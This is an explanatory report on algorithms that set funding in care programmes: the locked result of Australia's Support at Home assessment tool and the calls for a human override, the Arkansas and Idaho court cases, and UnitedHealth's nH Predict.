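Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set the funding level for people assessed for Support at Home, Australia's federal scheme for older people's care in their own homes. Assessors must accept the result even if they think it is clinically wrong, and at first they had nobody to refer such cases to. In Mrs Hall's case, by contrast, a practice lead can settle the dispute over her ten hours because someone at the council has the power to change them. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, called for a law to allow human overrides, and a Senate committee did the same in November.

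### From an interview to a funding level

Organisations under contract to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing carry out the assessments. An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire about physical, cognitive and social needs. One algorithm then uses the answers to assign a classification, which determines how much money the person gets for care each year. Another uses them to assign a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for that money.

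There are eight funding levels. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* puts the lowest at A$10,731 a year and the highest at A$78,106. A result one level too low can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. The previous scheme had four levels, so the level numbers in the two schemes are not directly comparable. A petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, describes someone with a brain tumour who went from level 3 of four to level 3 of eight. The petitioner, the person's partner, says that this is a fraction of the earlier support and that the person will have to give up physiotherapy.

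The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based. Emails and guidance released by the health department under freedom of information law give more detail. The department's *Dot points on override* (2026) describes three layers. One covers what the person can do, and another covers how well their current help meets their needs. The third covers "compounding factors", which make the person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help. This layer uses regression equations, which give each factor a weight derived from data. The same answers therefore always produce the same funding level, but nobody could work it out by hand without the equations.

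According to SocialMag, assessors still prepare the support plan and approve some services, within the limits of the result. They can influence the level through the answers they enter. If the IAT has a question about help at night, an assessor can record that Mrs Hall is alone for half the week, but otherwise nothing the assessor writes elsewhere will change the level. David Pocock, an independent senator, asked officials what the assessors were for if they could not override the algorithm and it ignored their qualitative input. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* summarises the answer given to the Senate hearing, which was that assessors are there to run the tool.

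### How the law removed the override

Under section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024, an official called an assessment delegate decides each person's classification level. The delegate must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules made under the Act. Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 contains the criteria for each level. According to the department's guidance, these criteria do not allow the delegate to choose an ongoing level other than the one the algorithm produces.

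In England, a council that locked the care-hours field so that staff could not change it would probably be fettering a discretion that Parliament had given it. That argument looks weak in Australia, because the rules give the delegate no discretion. But under the UK data protection regulator's draft test, approval by someone who cannot change the result would not count as meaningful human involvement.

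The software still has an override function, which prompts the assessor for a reason. The department allows assessors to use it for short-term help, such as end-of-life care or the period after a hospital stay, and for residential care when they are not also recommending ongoing home support. Under the assessment manual, assessors may not, for example, use it to move someone from level 3 to level 4. There is no exception for First Nations people, although the guidance encourages assessors to use culturally appropriate tests.

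The department told assessment organisations that it would monitor overrides from launch and raise any improper ones with them as part of managing their contracts. It promised a "supportive and educational approach". But the contracts are worth A$1.5 billion over five years, according to ANAO, so the organisations had a strong reason to keep their assessors within the guidance.

HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, reports that assessors had been told they could apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results. Yet The Medical Republic reports evidence to the Senate that the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, more than a year before the launch. In mid-October 2025 officials were still discussing how to explain the restriction. The department scheduled the revised manual for release on 31 October, the day before the launch, and prepared talking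 points that presented the restriction as a clarification.

According to the petition, other released emails show that three days before the launch, the department warned Sam Rae, the aged care minister, that assessors would be unable to override the result. Lynda Henderson, who was in the working group that helped design the IAT, told reporters of her "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

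### What the 2023 trial tested

The department prepared an answer for assessors who doubted that the algorithm would get the level right: the algorithm was built on data from over 22,000 assessments. These came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data, and its report, one of the released documents, gives much less support for a locked result than the department's answer suggests.

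Taylor Fry examined the data, not the algorithm. It mainly considered whether the data were good enough for a classification system that would work alongside funding assessments without directly determining funding. The possibility that a human would still make the final decision was important to its opinion. Its remit did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove that human. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period with no direct effect on funding.

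The trial collected little data on some conditions. The incontinence and depression scales each appeared in fewer than 3% of the 22,002 assessments (at most 660), probably because few people met the criteria for them. Assessors also made little use of the memory and thinking tests until the department reminded them halfway through the trial. An algorithm built on these data would have had relatively few examples of people with several of these problems at once.

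A Hindustan Times article critical of the algorithm describes a more basic gap, which is that experts used the assessment answers to estimate how much support someone would need. Ideally, developers would assess many people, record the care they received and check which amounts led to good outcomes. The IAT also combines 11 separately validated tests, whose errors can add up. The article found no public evidence that anyone had compared the algorithm's levels with what later happened to people.

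What later happens to one person cannot prove that their funding level was right, but researchers could compare hospital admissions or moves into nursing homes among similar people just above and just below the cutoff between two levels. If those just below it did much worse, the lower level would probably be too low for them.

According to Aged Care Guide, a Senate hearing revealed that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. The department points to the 2023 trial and to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that led to changes in the algorithm. Both claims can be true, because the department had tested the questions on a large scale but not the final algorithm under the new law with the override removed.

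### Review requests and their results

An older person who disagrees with the level, or her registered supporter, has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider it. By early June 2026 officials had confirmed 989 requests for review, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. Opposition politician David Batt's page *Aged care assessments from humans not AI* says the 989 came in the first five months, which would be about 14 times the 2024–25 monthly rate.

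Part of this increase probably has nothing to do with accuracy. The new scheme attracted a lot of publicity, and when an assessor cannot correct a result during the assessment, a family that wants it changed has to appeal. If assessors continued at the 2024–25 pace of at least 200,000 assessments a year, only just over 1% of the people they assessed asked for a review.

By early June the department had finalised 606 requests. The four results that Aged Care Guide lists add up to only 541.

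| Result | Requests | Share of 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| Request without legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not in any published category | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers changed 132 (59%) of the 224 decisions they are known to have affirmed or changed. This share is uncertain because of the 65 missing requests. It would be 46% if reviewers affirmed all of those decisions and 68% if they changed all of them.

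These percentages don't measure the algorithm's error rate. People who ask for a review are more likely to have a result that looks wrong, and hardly anyone appeals because their funding is too high. But many people with a wrong result never appeal. Hindustan Times notes that families often do not know the reasoning behind the level and can find the process cumbersome and stressful. The 215 withdrawals are also hard to interpret, since people might withdraw because they had obtained a new assessment or were exhausted.

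It is also unclear what the reviewers corrected. If they must follow the same rules as delegates, they can change a level only when someone recorded the answers wrongly or the software misapplied the rules. They would have to affirm a level correctly calculated from accurate answers, even if it left the person without enough care. The 92 affirmed decisions may include such cases.

### From complaints to an override bill

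The complaints reached the federal parliament in February 2026. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Monique Ryan, an independent MP, asked Rae whether the reforms were "robo aged care". The phrase refers to Robodebt, an earlier government scheme whose automated system calculated debts incorrectly. When the department attributed wrong results to the assessors, Ryan replied that it had missed the point, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*.

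The Ombudsman began investigating in April. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) noted that he was then examining complaints about the system, not the algorithm itself. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, a progressive condition that weakens the muscles, wanted him to go further. Its *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) argued that an inquiry limited to complaints could miss the central problem.

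The government responded with a separate pathway for people with motor neurone disease. A pathway for one diagnosis is quick to justify because a doctor can confirm who qualifies. But it does not help people with brain tumours or other progressive diseases, whose needs the algorithm may underestimate in the same way.

On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, sponsored jointly by the Greens, the opposition Coalition and Pocock. The governing Labor Party voted against it. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, qualified assessors could overturn a result only if they believed that the IAT had under-identified a person's needs or priority. Ageing Australia, an industry body, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Care providers earn more when clients receive more funding, so its examples need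 independent checking, but families and assessors made similar complaints.

Earlier that day, Rae had announced the government's own change, a new layer of intervention for contested decisions, which the department would develop over the Australian winter, according to Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. An assessor can refer a wrong result to the department but cannot override it. The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* objected that the change would cover only "outlier" cases. A route limited to outliers would miss an error that affected a whole group, such as the algorithm giving too little to everyone who is alone at night.

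The Nationals' press release *Coalition puts the care back into aged care* says that the bill "passed", but it had passed only the Senate, and a bill needs the support of both houses to become law. The petition accuses the government of blocking it in the House of Representatives. The bill had evidently not become law by late November, because the Senate committee was still asking for the same power.

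On 6 October the department published information about how the funding algorithm works. On 16 October the government announced a new review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027.

| Route | Who can start it | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | An assessment delegate, within 42 days of the decision | An error in the assessment |
| Reconsideration | The older person or her registered supporter, within 28 days of notice | The classification decision |
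| Escalation, announced in July 2026 | An assessor, who refers the case to the department | An "outlier" result, according to the Greens |
| New review route, expected in January 2027 | Not settled in the published accounts | A result in exceptional circumstances |
| Override bill, passed only by the Senate | A qualified assessor | A funding level or priority that is too low |

Only the bill would let the assessor correct the result immediately. Someone using the other routes may have to manage on the lower level while they wait. Asking for a completely new assessment could also be slow. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days.

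### The Ombudsman's findings

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. He thought a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent. Orange City Life quotes him as saying that the department had not understood key parts of the legal framework it had created, and might still not understand them. The emails from October 2025 fit this criticism, since officials were still working out the limits of the override two weeks before the launch.

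Anderson made ten recommendations. The main one was a law that would allow assessment delegates to substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The Senate's bill is narrower because it covers only underestimates, and it would give the power to qualified assessors instead of delegates. Delegates can keep decisions more consistent across many cases, but they may not have met the person.

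The department "noted" this recommendation, which commits it to nothing, and pointed to its narrower escalation process for complex cases. Anderson doubted that the route announced in July was sufficient. He welcomed the October announcement but still wanted more fundamental changes.

Transparency was another main concern. Anderson called the IAT a "technological black box" because the public could not see how answers became results. In October 2025 an official had written in an email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box model. Both descriptions are fair, because officials with access to the equations could trace any result, but families and outside experts could not, since the rules set out only the first two layers.

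Anderson also found that the department had failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, the public inquiry into that scheme. The first was that agencies should explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a way to seek review, and publish the rules and algorithms they use. The second was to have a watchdog monitor and audit such decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* reports his earlier finding that another automated system had unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments.

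He said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information published on 6 October to reproduce assessment results. An advocate could test this by entering a client's answers into the published formulas and checking whether they produce the same level. A match would show that the software follows its rules, but not that the level provides enough care. It also would not explain the waiting time unless the priority rules were public too. One family complained to Anderson that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

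The report also found weaknesses in the human part of the system. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises a Guardian article, says the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications or ensured that assessment organisations met the quality-control terms in their contracts. SocialMag adds that the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults. These checks would matter even more if Parliament restored the override power, because an override by someone without the required qualifications might be no better than the result it replaced.

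Anderson based his case for an override on the lack of legal power, explanation and checking. He did not test the algorithm's clinical accuracy or establish how often people received a wrong result, and he called for an independent clinical evaluation to do so. Orange City Life reported that many results were inappropriate, but the investigation did not measure how many.

### The Senate committee's interim report

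The Senate's community affairs committee was conducting a broader inquiry into Support at Home, including prices, financial hardship, remote areas and the effect on hospitals (Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs, *Support at Home Program*). In its interim report, published in late November 2026, the committee recommended letting clinicians override the assessment algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).

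The Senate committee made 19 recommendations, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of a report by the broadcaster ABC. The committee wanted the law changed immediately so that a person could intervene at the point of assessment. Senators argued that the algorithms often underestimated need. HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight* adds that the committee was concerned that a recent mechanism for people with complex needs lacked flexibility at that stage.

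The committee's view is evidence of how the system looked to those who testified, but it does not include the missing error rate. People with bad experiences are more likely than satisfied people to give evidence to a parliamentary inquiry. The parties also had positions to defend. The Coalition and the Greens had sponsored the override bill, and Labor senators declined to comment further until the final report. The committee extended its inquiry to November 2027.

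### The government's case for a locked result

The government argues that aged care money is limited and that a standard calculation distributes it consistently. It has some grounds for distrusting the old system. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports Rae's claim that the old system misallocated A$4 billion, and accepts that this may well be true. The Council of Elders (2026), the government's advisory body of older people, also noted that unfairness had been common under it.

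Rae's A$4 billion figure would support preventing assessors from changing the algorithm's result only if their discretion had caused the errors. As Healthed reports it, the figure does not separate assessors' mistakes from other causes, such as outdated assessments or a system with too few funding levels. It also does not show that the new algorithm makes fewer errors.

Preventing assessors from changing the algorithm's result ensures consistency only after the interview, because two assessors may record different answers for the same person. The Council of Elders said this was happening and attributed it to inconsistent training. The department's explanation for wrong results, that assessors had made mistakes, also implies that answers vary. The restriction stops an assessor from correcting a result that she can see is out of line with similar cases. The department could measure consistency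 by sending two assessors separately to the same few hundred people and comparing the resulting funding levels.

The objection about cost is stronger. About 390,000 people had ongoing packages on 30 June 2026. If overrides moved 5% of them up one level, each of those 19,500 people would receive between A$5,300 and A$20,000 more a year, or about A$103 million to A$390 million in total. That is less than 1% of the A$44 billion aged care budget that Rae cites. But over 106,000 people were still waiting for help they had been approved for, and within a fixed budget, raising some people's funding would make others wait longer.

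Money was apparently not the only limit. Rebekha Sharkie, a minor-party MP, told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the previous financial year. Rae blamed providers for expanding more slowly than he had expected. If he is right, some of the extra money could pay for higher awards, but people might struggle to find anyone to provide the additional hours.

The government has also commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms, and plans to publish the report in the first half of 2027. It is reasonable to wait for the report before redesigning the algorithm, because nobody yet knows how often or in which direction the results are wrong. The review is a weaker reason to delay letting delegates override those results. Delegates could use a temporary override power in the meantime, and their written reasons would give the reviewers a list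 of circumstances the algorithm handles badly.

### Calculated budgets for disabled people

Australia plans a similar change to the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Amendments to the scheme's law in 2024 provide for officials to calculate budgets from a needs assessment, using a method the government prescribes. Until now, planners have largely built each budget from the particular supports a person needs.

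Parliament has since passed another bill on the scheme. The bill clarifies who can join, how the scheme manages plans and how people can use their funding, according to *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026*, from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. As in home care, it matters whether an official can depart from the calculated amount when the assessment has missed something. If the prescribed method is binding, she may again have to approve a budget she believes is wrong.

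Before the new budgets take effect, the government could follow Taylor Fry's advice about home care and run the calculation for a period without using it to set anyone's funding. Planners would set budgets as usual without seeing the calculated amount, and independent specialists would then examine the cases where the two amounts differed most.

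## Court cases and cancelled systems

Several American states use a formula to decide how much support disabled people get, and judges in Arkansas and Idaho have stopped the resulting cuts. Both cases concern Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The judges ruled mainly on how the states had adopted, built and explained their formulas, and did not decide how many hours of care anyone needed.

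### How Arkansas sorted people into 23 groups

Until 2016 a state nurse in Arkansas visited each applicant, asked questions and decided how many hours of help at home to award. In January 2016 the state merged two home-care programmes into ARChoices and took this decision away from the nurses. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says federal officials had approved the merger on the understanding that the department would start using an objective tool to set hours. State officials also claimed that nurses' discretion invited favouritism. Recipients replied that the state had no evidence of this, according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018).

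Nurses still asked more than 280 questions, but only about 60 of the answers affected the hours. The software scored these answers and followed a kind of flowchart to place the person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of weekly hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide from the claimants' lawyers, says everyday tasks were scored from 0 (independent) to 6 (total dependence), with 3 meaning limited assistance and 4 extensive assistance. For some people, a one-point difference on a few items changed the award by dozens of hours a month. If Mrs Hall had lived in Arkansas, a nurse might have unknowingly settled most of her award by choosing between "limited" and "extensive" help with getting out of bed.

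The formula determined only how much care one group received compared with another. State officials chose the actual hours, so even if everyone had been placed in the right group, they could all have received too little care. Legal Aid says the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it based those hours on.

According to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020), the state had been paying Bradley Ledgerwood's parents to give him 56 hours of care a week. Ledgerwood, after whom the main case is named, has cerebral palsy. Tammy Dobbs, who has the same condition, went from 56 hours to 32. In May 2016 the department found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Officials said that a substantial share had gained hours, but they published no figures on the size of the cuts or increases.

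Around 100 people went to Legal Aid within a year. Most had been getting at least 40 hours of care and had lost between 20% and 60% of it. The lawyers thought the most severely disabled people had suffered most. They may be right, but people who lose a lot of care are also the most likely to look for a lawyer.

### The errors that came out in court

In its first lawsuit, in 2016, Legal Aid argued that the state had neither told people properly about the change nor given them a workable way to challenge it. At the trial that October, Legal Aid's lawyer, Kevin De Liban, questioned Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor and president of InterRAI, the non-profit research network that designed the system. De Liban asked him to work out by hand which group one claimant, an elderly woman called Ethel Jacobs, belonged to. Fries went through her answers, and after a break the state's lawyer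 admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The state restored her hours.

A private company, the Center for Information Management, had installed a version of the formula that left out diabetes. Fries later estimated that this left about 19% of recipients worse off. He denied that it was an error, because New York used the same version and he considered the choice between including and excluding diabetes very marginal. But in his own report, he rated the version with diabetes a slightly better match for Arkansas.

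Nobody disputes that the company coded cerebral palsy wrongly. The mistake produced incorrect results for hundreds of people, most of whom were given too few hours. The company's president called it "an error on our part". The Markup (2020) describes both the cerebral palsy and diabetes faults as failures by the company, which is fair for cerebral palsy but leaves out Fries's defence of the diabetes version.

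Case-by-case checks were a poor way to find such faults. Nurses could not change the hours and, according to De Liban, told people the computer was responsible. Legal Aid reports that the head of the responsible division testified he could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could. At one point, De Liban counted 196 people who had appealed, and nine of them won, mostly on procedural grounds. If the programme had as many recipients then as it did in 2018 (8,800), the diabetes version alone reduced the hours of nearly 1,700 people.

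When officials learned of the cerebral palsy fault, some suggested in emails that people who had not appealed had given up their right to challenge the cut. A colleague replied that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do". Under the first argument, people would have been responsible for finding a software error that the department had missed.

De Liban also collected results that he thought absurd, such as an assessor recording no foot problems for a person who had no foot. De Liban claimed that the same person could get very different scores with no change in condition, but Fries said research showed that this rarely happened. Fries had advised the state to phase in the new hours or let existing recipients keep their old ones, and to give staff some room to adjust the results. He said state officials had ignored him.

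### What the Ledgerwood ruling decided

A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas gave the claimants only part of what they wanted. In July, in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), he declined to bar the questionnaire or the programme as a whole. In November, the court ruled for Jacobs on the notices, which had failed to explain her cut, but rejected her claim that the programme lacked standards people could find out. The state rewrote its notices and started using the formula again.

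Seven recipients, including Ledgerwood, sued in a state court on 26 January 2017. They argued that the department had broken Arkansas's Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give public notice of new rules. In its notice about the merged programme, the department had not mentioned that a formula would replace the nurses' judgement. The claimants alleged an average cut of 43%, according to a summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

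Twelve days later the judge, Wendell Griffen, temporarily stopped the department from reassessing those seven people and cutting their hours. The state's Supreme Court upheld this order in November 2017. According to Midpage (2017), a legal research site, the harms the seven people described included going without food, staying in soiled clothing and a greater risk of falls, and the court accepted that money could not make up for them.

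On 14 May 2018 Griffen barred the department from using the formula to set anyone's hours until it had adopted the rule properly. By then the department had been using it for more than 28 months. He based the ban on the defective public notice, not on the coding errors, and did not need to decide whether the formula was accurate.

After the ban, Legal Aid wanted nurses to set the hours again, as they had before 2016. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that a federal official said this was not allowed, because the federal government had approved the programme on the basis of the formula and would not approve a "subjective methodology such as professional discretion". De Liban said the official was answering a short, slanted letter from the state and might not have known all the facts. By 11 June, 870 applications were waiting and 1,360 people were overdue for their annual assessment. The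 ban was meant to protect people who already had care, but it left new applicants without any. The state might have avoided this if it had been able, or willing, to use nurses.

The department had also tried to bring back the formula with an emergency rule in the same week as the ban. Griffen suspended that rule and found the department in contempt of court, but the state's Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The department then adopted a new rule, in force from 1 October 2018. Griffen's court accepted it and lifted the ban after about 20 weeks. The Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the state's appeal in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) because there was nothing left to decide. A ban imposed for inadequate notice can be lifted as soon as the agency publishes proper notice, whether or not the calculation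 has improved.

### The replacement and its own lawsuit

In January 2019 Arkansas moved to a different tool. A nurse from Optum, a private company, asks the questions, and an algorithm uses the answers to decide whether the person qualifies for care. The department then sets the hours in a separate service plan. The old formula had cut people's hours, but the new algorithm found 30% of those on the programme ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the claimants' lawyers.

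The next lawsuit, *Elder v. Putnam* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2021), concerned care during appeals. Medicaid rules let people who appeal in time keep their existing care until the hearing. Three recipients alleged that the department had cut off or reduced their care anyway. Ginger Elder, who had been getting about 30 hours a week, said she had no services for two months in 2019. The recipients also alleged that the department's computers were programmed to reduce care within ten days of the notice, and that staff in several offices had to enter information by hand to prevent it.

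The court refused to dismiss the case, which means only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. In August 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 and change its procedures (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*, 2023). If the claimants' account of how the computers worked is right, the cut happened by default and several people had to act to stop it, so a worker who agreed with an appeal could still have failed to protect the person.

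Stopping a tool in one state does not affect its designer's other customers. KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026) summarises a September report by NBC News that nearly 900 people with developmental disabilities had their funding cut after Nebraska adopted an InterRAI tool. Ohio and Indiana are also introducing InterRAI tools. Just over a year after the Nebraska system launched, parents told a state advisory committee about what they saw as its flaws, according to News From The States. These reports do not show that Nebraska's tool shares the faults found in Arkansas, since InterRAI designs a family of assessments and each state chooses its own funding levels.

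### Idaho's secret budget formula

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget, and the services in their plan cannot cost more than that unless they win an appeal. In July 2011 the state changed the formula for calculating these budgets, including which facts about a person it used, how much each fact added, and the amount that was the same for everyone (Midpage, 2015). Some budgets fell by as much as 42%. The notices people received gave the new amount but no reason for the change.

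When people asked how the state had calculated their budgets, officials refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in 2012, in K.W. v. Armstrong. The ACLU's lawyer told a US Senate committee that the families got access to the formula only through this litigation (Eppink, 2023, *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*).

The court ordered the state to restore services to their level before July 2011 and to make no further reductions without adequate notice and a fair hearing. The order at first covered only the people who had sued, but in March 2014 the judge extended it to everyone in the programme (*Memorandum Decision and Order*, 2014). He also rejected the state's revised notices, because recipients would still struggle to learn why their budgets had fallen. A federal appeal court agreed in 2015.

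Judge Lynn Winmill ruled on the formula itself in the *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2016). The litigation had exposed several defects:

- The state had built the formula on badly flawed data. It threw most of the records away and used what was left.
- People who lost money got no explanation and had no written standards to consult.
- Many had no relative, guardian or paid helper who could assist them with a challenge.
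- Those who decided appeals did not understand the formula either. Eppink says they regarded it as "beyond my authority and my expertise" to question a result.

If the discarded records belonged mainly to people with unusual needs, the formula would have served those people worst, but the court is not reported to have found that this happened.

Inlander's *Federal judge rules that Idaho department made 'arbitrary' cuts to disability funding* (2016) reports that a federal judge ordered Idaho to restore $30 million in a case covering 4,000 people. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Questions and Answers about the Idaho adult DD class action lawsuit*, the state had 90 days to propose four plans, including one to fix the budget tool. Another had to let people see every part of their assessment they needed in order to challenge a reduction, and give the disputed parts to whoever decided the appeal.

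A settlement later in 2016 required the state to develop a new system with advice from participants and their families. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps carry out its orders, to speed up the work. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* says the state has still not introduced a fair system. This is the judgement of the claimants' lawyers, but the appointment of a special master eight years after the settlement supports their complaint about delay.

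Idaho's fallback was easier to operate than the one Arkansas needed because officials could look up what each person had received before July 2011 and pay that amount without reassessing anyone. But an old budget becomes less suitable as a person's needs change, and new applicants don't have one.

### nH Predict and care after hospital

Many older Americans get Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65, through a private insurer under Medicare Advantage. The insurer decides whether to pay for care in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit after a hospital stay, and for how long. The nH Predict software compares a patient with earlier patients and estimates how many days of this care the patient will need. Its maker, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare and Optum, the company that assesses people in Arkansas.

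Such a prediction can be right on average and still be a poor guide to when to stop paying. If the estimate is 17 days and half of similar patients need care for longer, an insurer that always stopped paying on day 17 would cut those patients off too early.

Bob Herman, a reporter at the medical news site STAT, began investigating payment denials in November 2022 after a source who runs nursing homes complained about them. In KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines*, he recalls the source saying that insurers attributed the denials to an algorithm that gave patients "only 17 days". Herman and his colleague Casey Ross later reported that managers had pressed naviHealth's staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a single 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours, which would leave staff no real discretion. If managers applied the target to a worker's average,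 the worker could still approve a long stay but would have to offset it with shorter stays for other patients.

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They alleged that the company had used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and that 90% of its denials were wrong. That figure is based on denials that patients appealed, and the families alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers, 20 people in 10,000 would appeal and 18 would win, which is little evidence of whether the other 9,980 were wrongly denied.

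UnitedHealth says nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, and says decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the person's plan. The reported 1% target fits less easily with this account, because staff under pressure to meet it could treat the guide as a limit.

In October 2024, a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for requests for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled, from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. UnitedHealth objected that the report misrepresented Medicare Advantage and the company's practices. The figures are stronger evidence than the lawsuit's 90%, because they cover all requests and not only appeals. But they concern requests for approval before care begins, while nH Predict estimates how long care should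 last. They do not show that the tool caused the increase or that the refusals were wrong.

An insurer may have good reasons to refuse some requests. *The AIgorithm That Said No*, an opinion piece from the American Council on Science and Health, points out that Medicare allows insurers to control the use of services and expects them to prevent waste. It argues that setting a model to deny too much care, knowing that few patients appeal, would be bad faith rather than a statistical problem. An outsider would need to see how the company set the tool and how it measured staff to distinguish legitimate refusals from bad faith.

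Since January 2024, Medicare's rules have required these insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. Medicare officials explained that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long someone will need care, but may not end the care because of that prediction alone. Enforcing the rule still requires an inspector or a court to establish whether the person who signed a denial actually considered the patient.

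In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims because Medicare law overrode them. He allowed two to proceed, both about whether the company had broken its contract with patients by letting software do work it had promised clinical staff would do, but he did not decide whether it had. It is uncertain how far the case had progressed by late 2026, so the families' central allegation should be treated as unproven.

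### Why other public bodies cancelled their systems

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled. The systems were used in areas such as child welfare, policing and benefit fraud, so the study is not specific to adult care.

The most common reason for cancelling a system was that the agency itself doubted whether it worked. Other reasons included protests by campaign groups, critical media coverage, legal action, and concerns about privacy or discrimination. Several reasons often applied to the same system. An agency that reviews its tool after hearing from campaigners may record only the disappointing review. The list is therefore a better guide to what contributed to a cancellation than to what started it.

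These 61 systems are not a representative sample of the software that public bodies use. The researchers could include only cancellations that left a public trace, and many councils could have dropped a tool without announcing it. Cases that reach court are even more unusual. Arkansas and Idaho made large, sudden cuts to care that people already had, and those people found lawyers who would work on their cases for years. A tool that gave every new applicant two hours too little care would probably produce no lawsuit, because applicants would have no earlier award to compare it with. Systems that work well would not appear in court records either. These cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often care software fails, or how often judges are needed to stop it.

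### Ten months from a legal warning to a pause

The Arkansas and Idaho cases took years partly because the states resisted. Governments can also be slow to act on problems raised from within, as happened outside social care with Australia's automated cancellation of job seekers' payments. A 2022 law change required officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but the automated process kept cancelling payments without that step. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that almost 10 months passed between a legal warning about the cancellations and the decision to pause them.

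A delay like this directly harms people. If a care system wrongly cut 40 people's hours each month, ten months of deliberation would mean 400 more people lost hours. Officials may need part of that time to check the legal advice and find out who is affected, but they can do this while the system is temporarily paused. A stop procedure agreed in advance would at least settle who has the power to order the pause.

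The delays in the table have different starting points because the public record does not give the same dates for every case, so comparing them does not show which bodies acted fastest.

| System | Trigger | Who decided | Delay | Fallback | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, home-care hours, 2016 | Cuts to care and a lawsuit over the public notice | A state judge | 12 days from the state lawsuit to protection for seven people; over 28 months from launch to the statewide ban | Disputed: Legal Aid proposed nurses' judgement, which a federal official ruled out | A ban until the state adopted a proper rule, about 20 weeks later |
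| Arkansas, replacement tool, 2019 | Cuts to care while people were appealing | The state, in a settlement | Just over four years from the first lawsuit to the settlement | Existing care should have continued until the hearing | $460,000 and changes to procedure; no ban on the tool |
| Idaho, disability budgets | Unexplained cuts and a secret formula | A federal judge | About 32 months from the new formula to protection for everyone in the programme | Services at their level before July 2011 | An order to restore $30 million, then a settlement that requires a new system |
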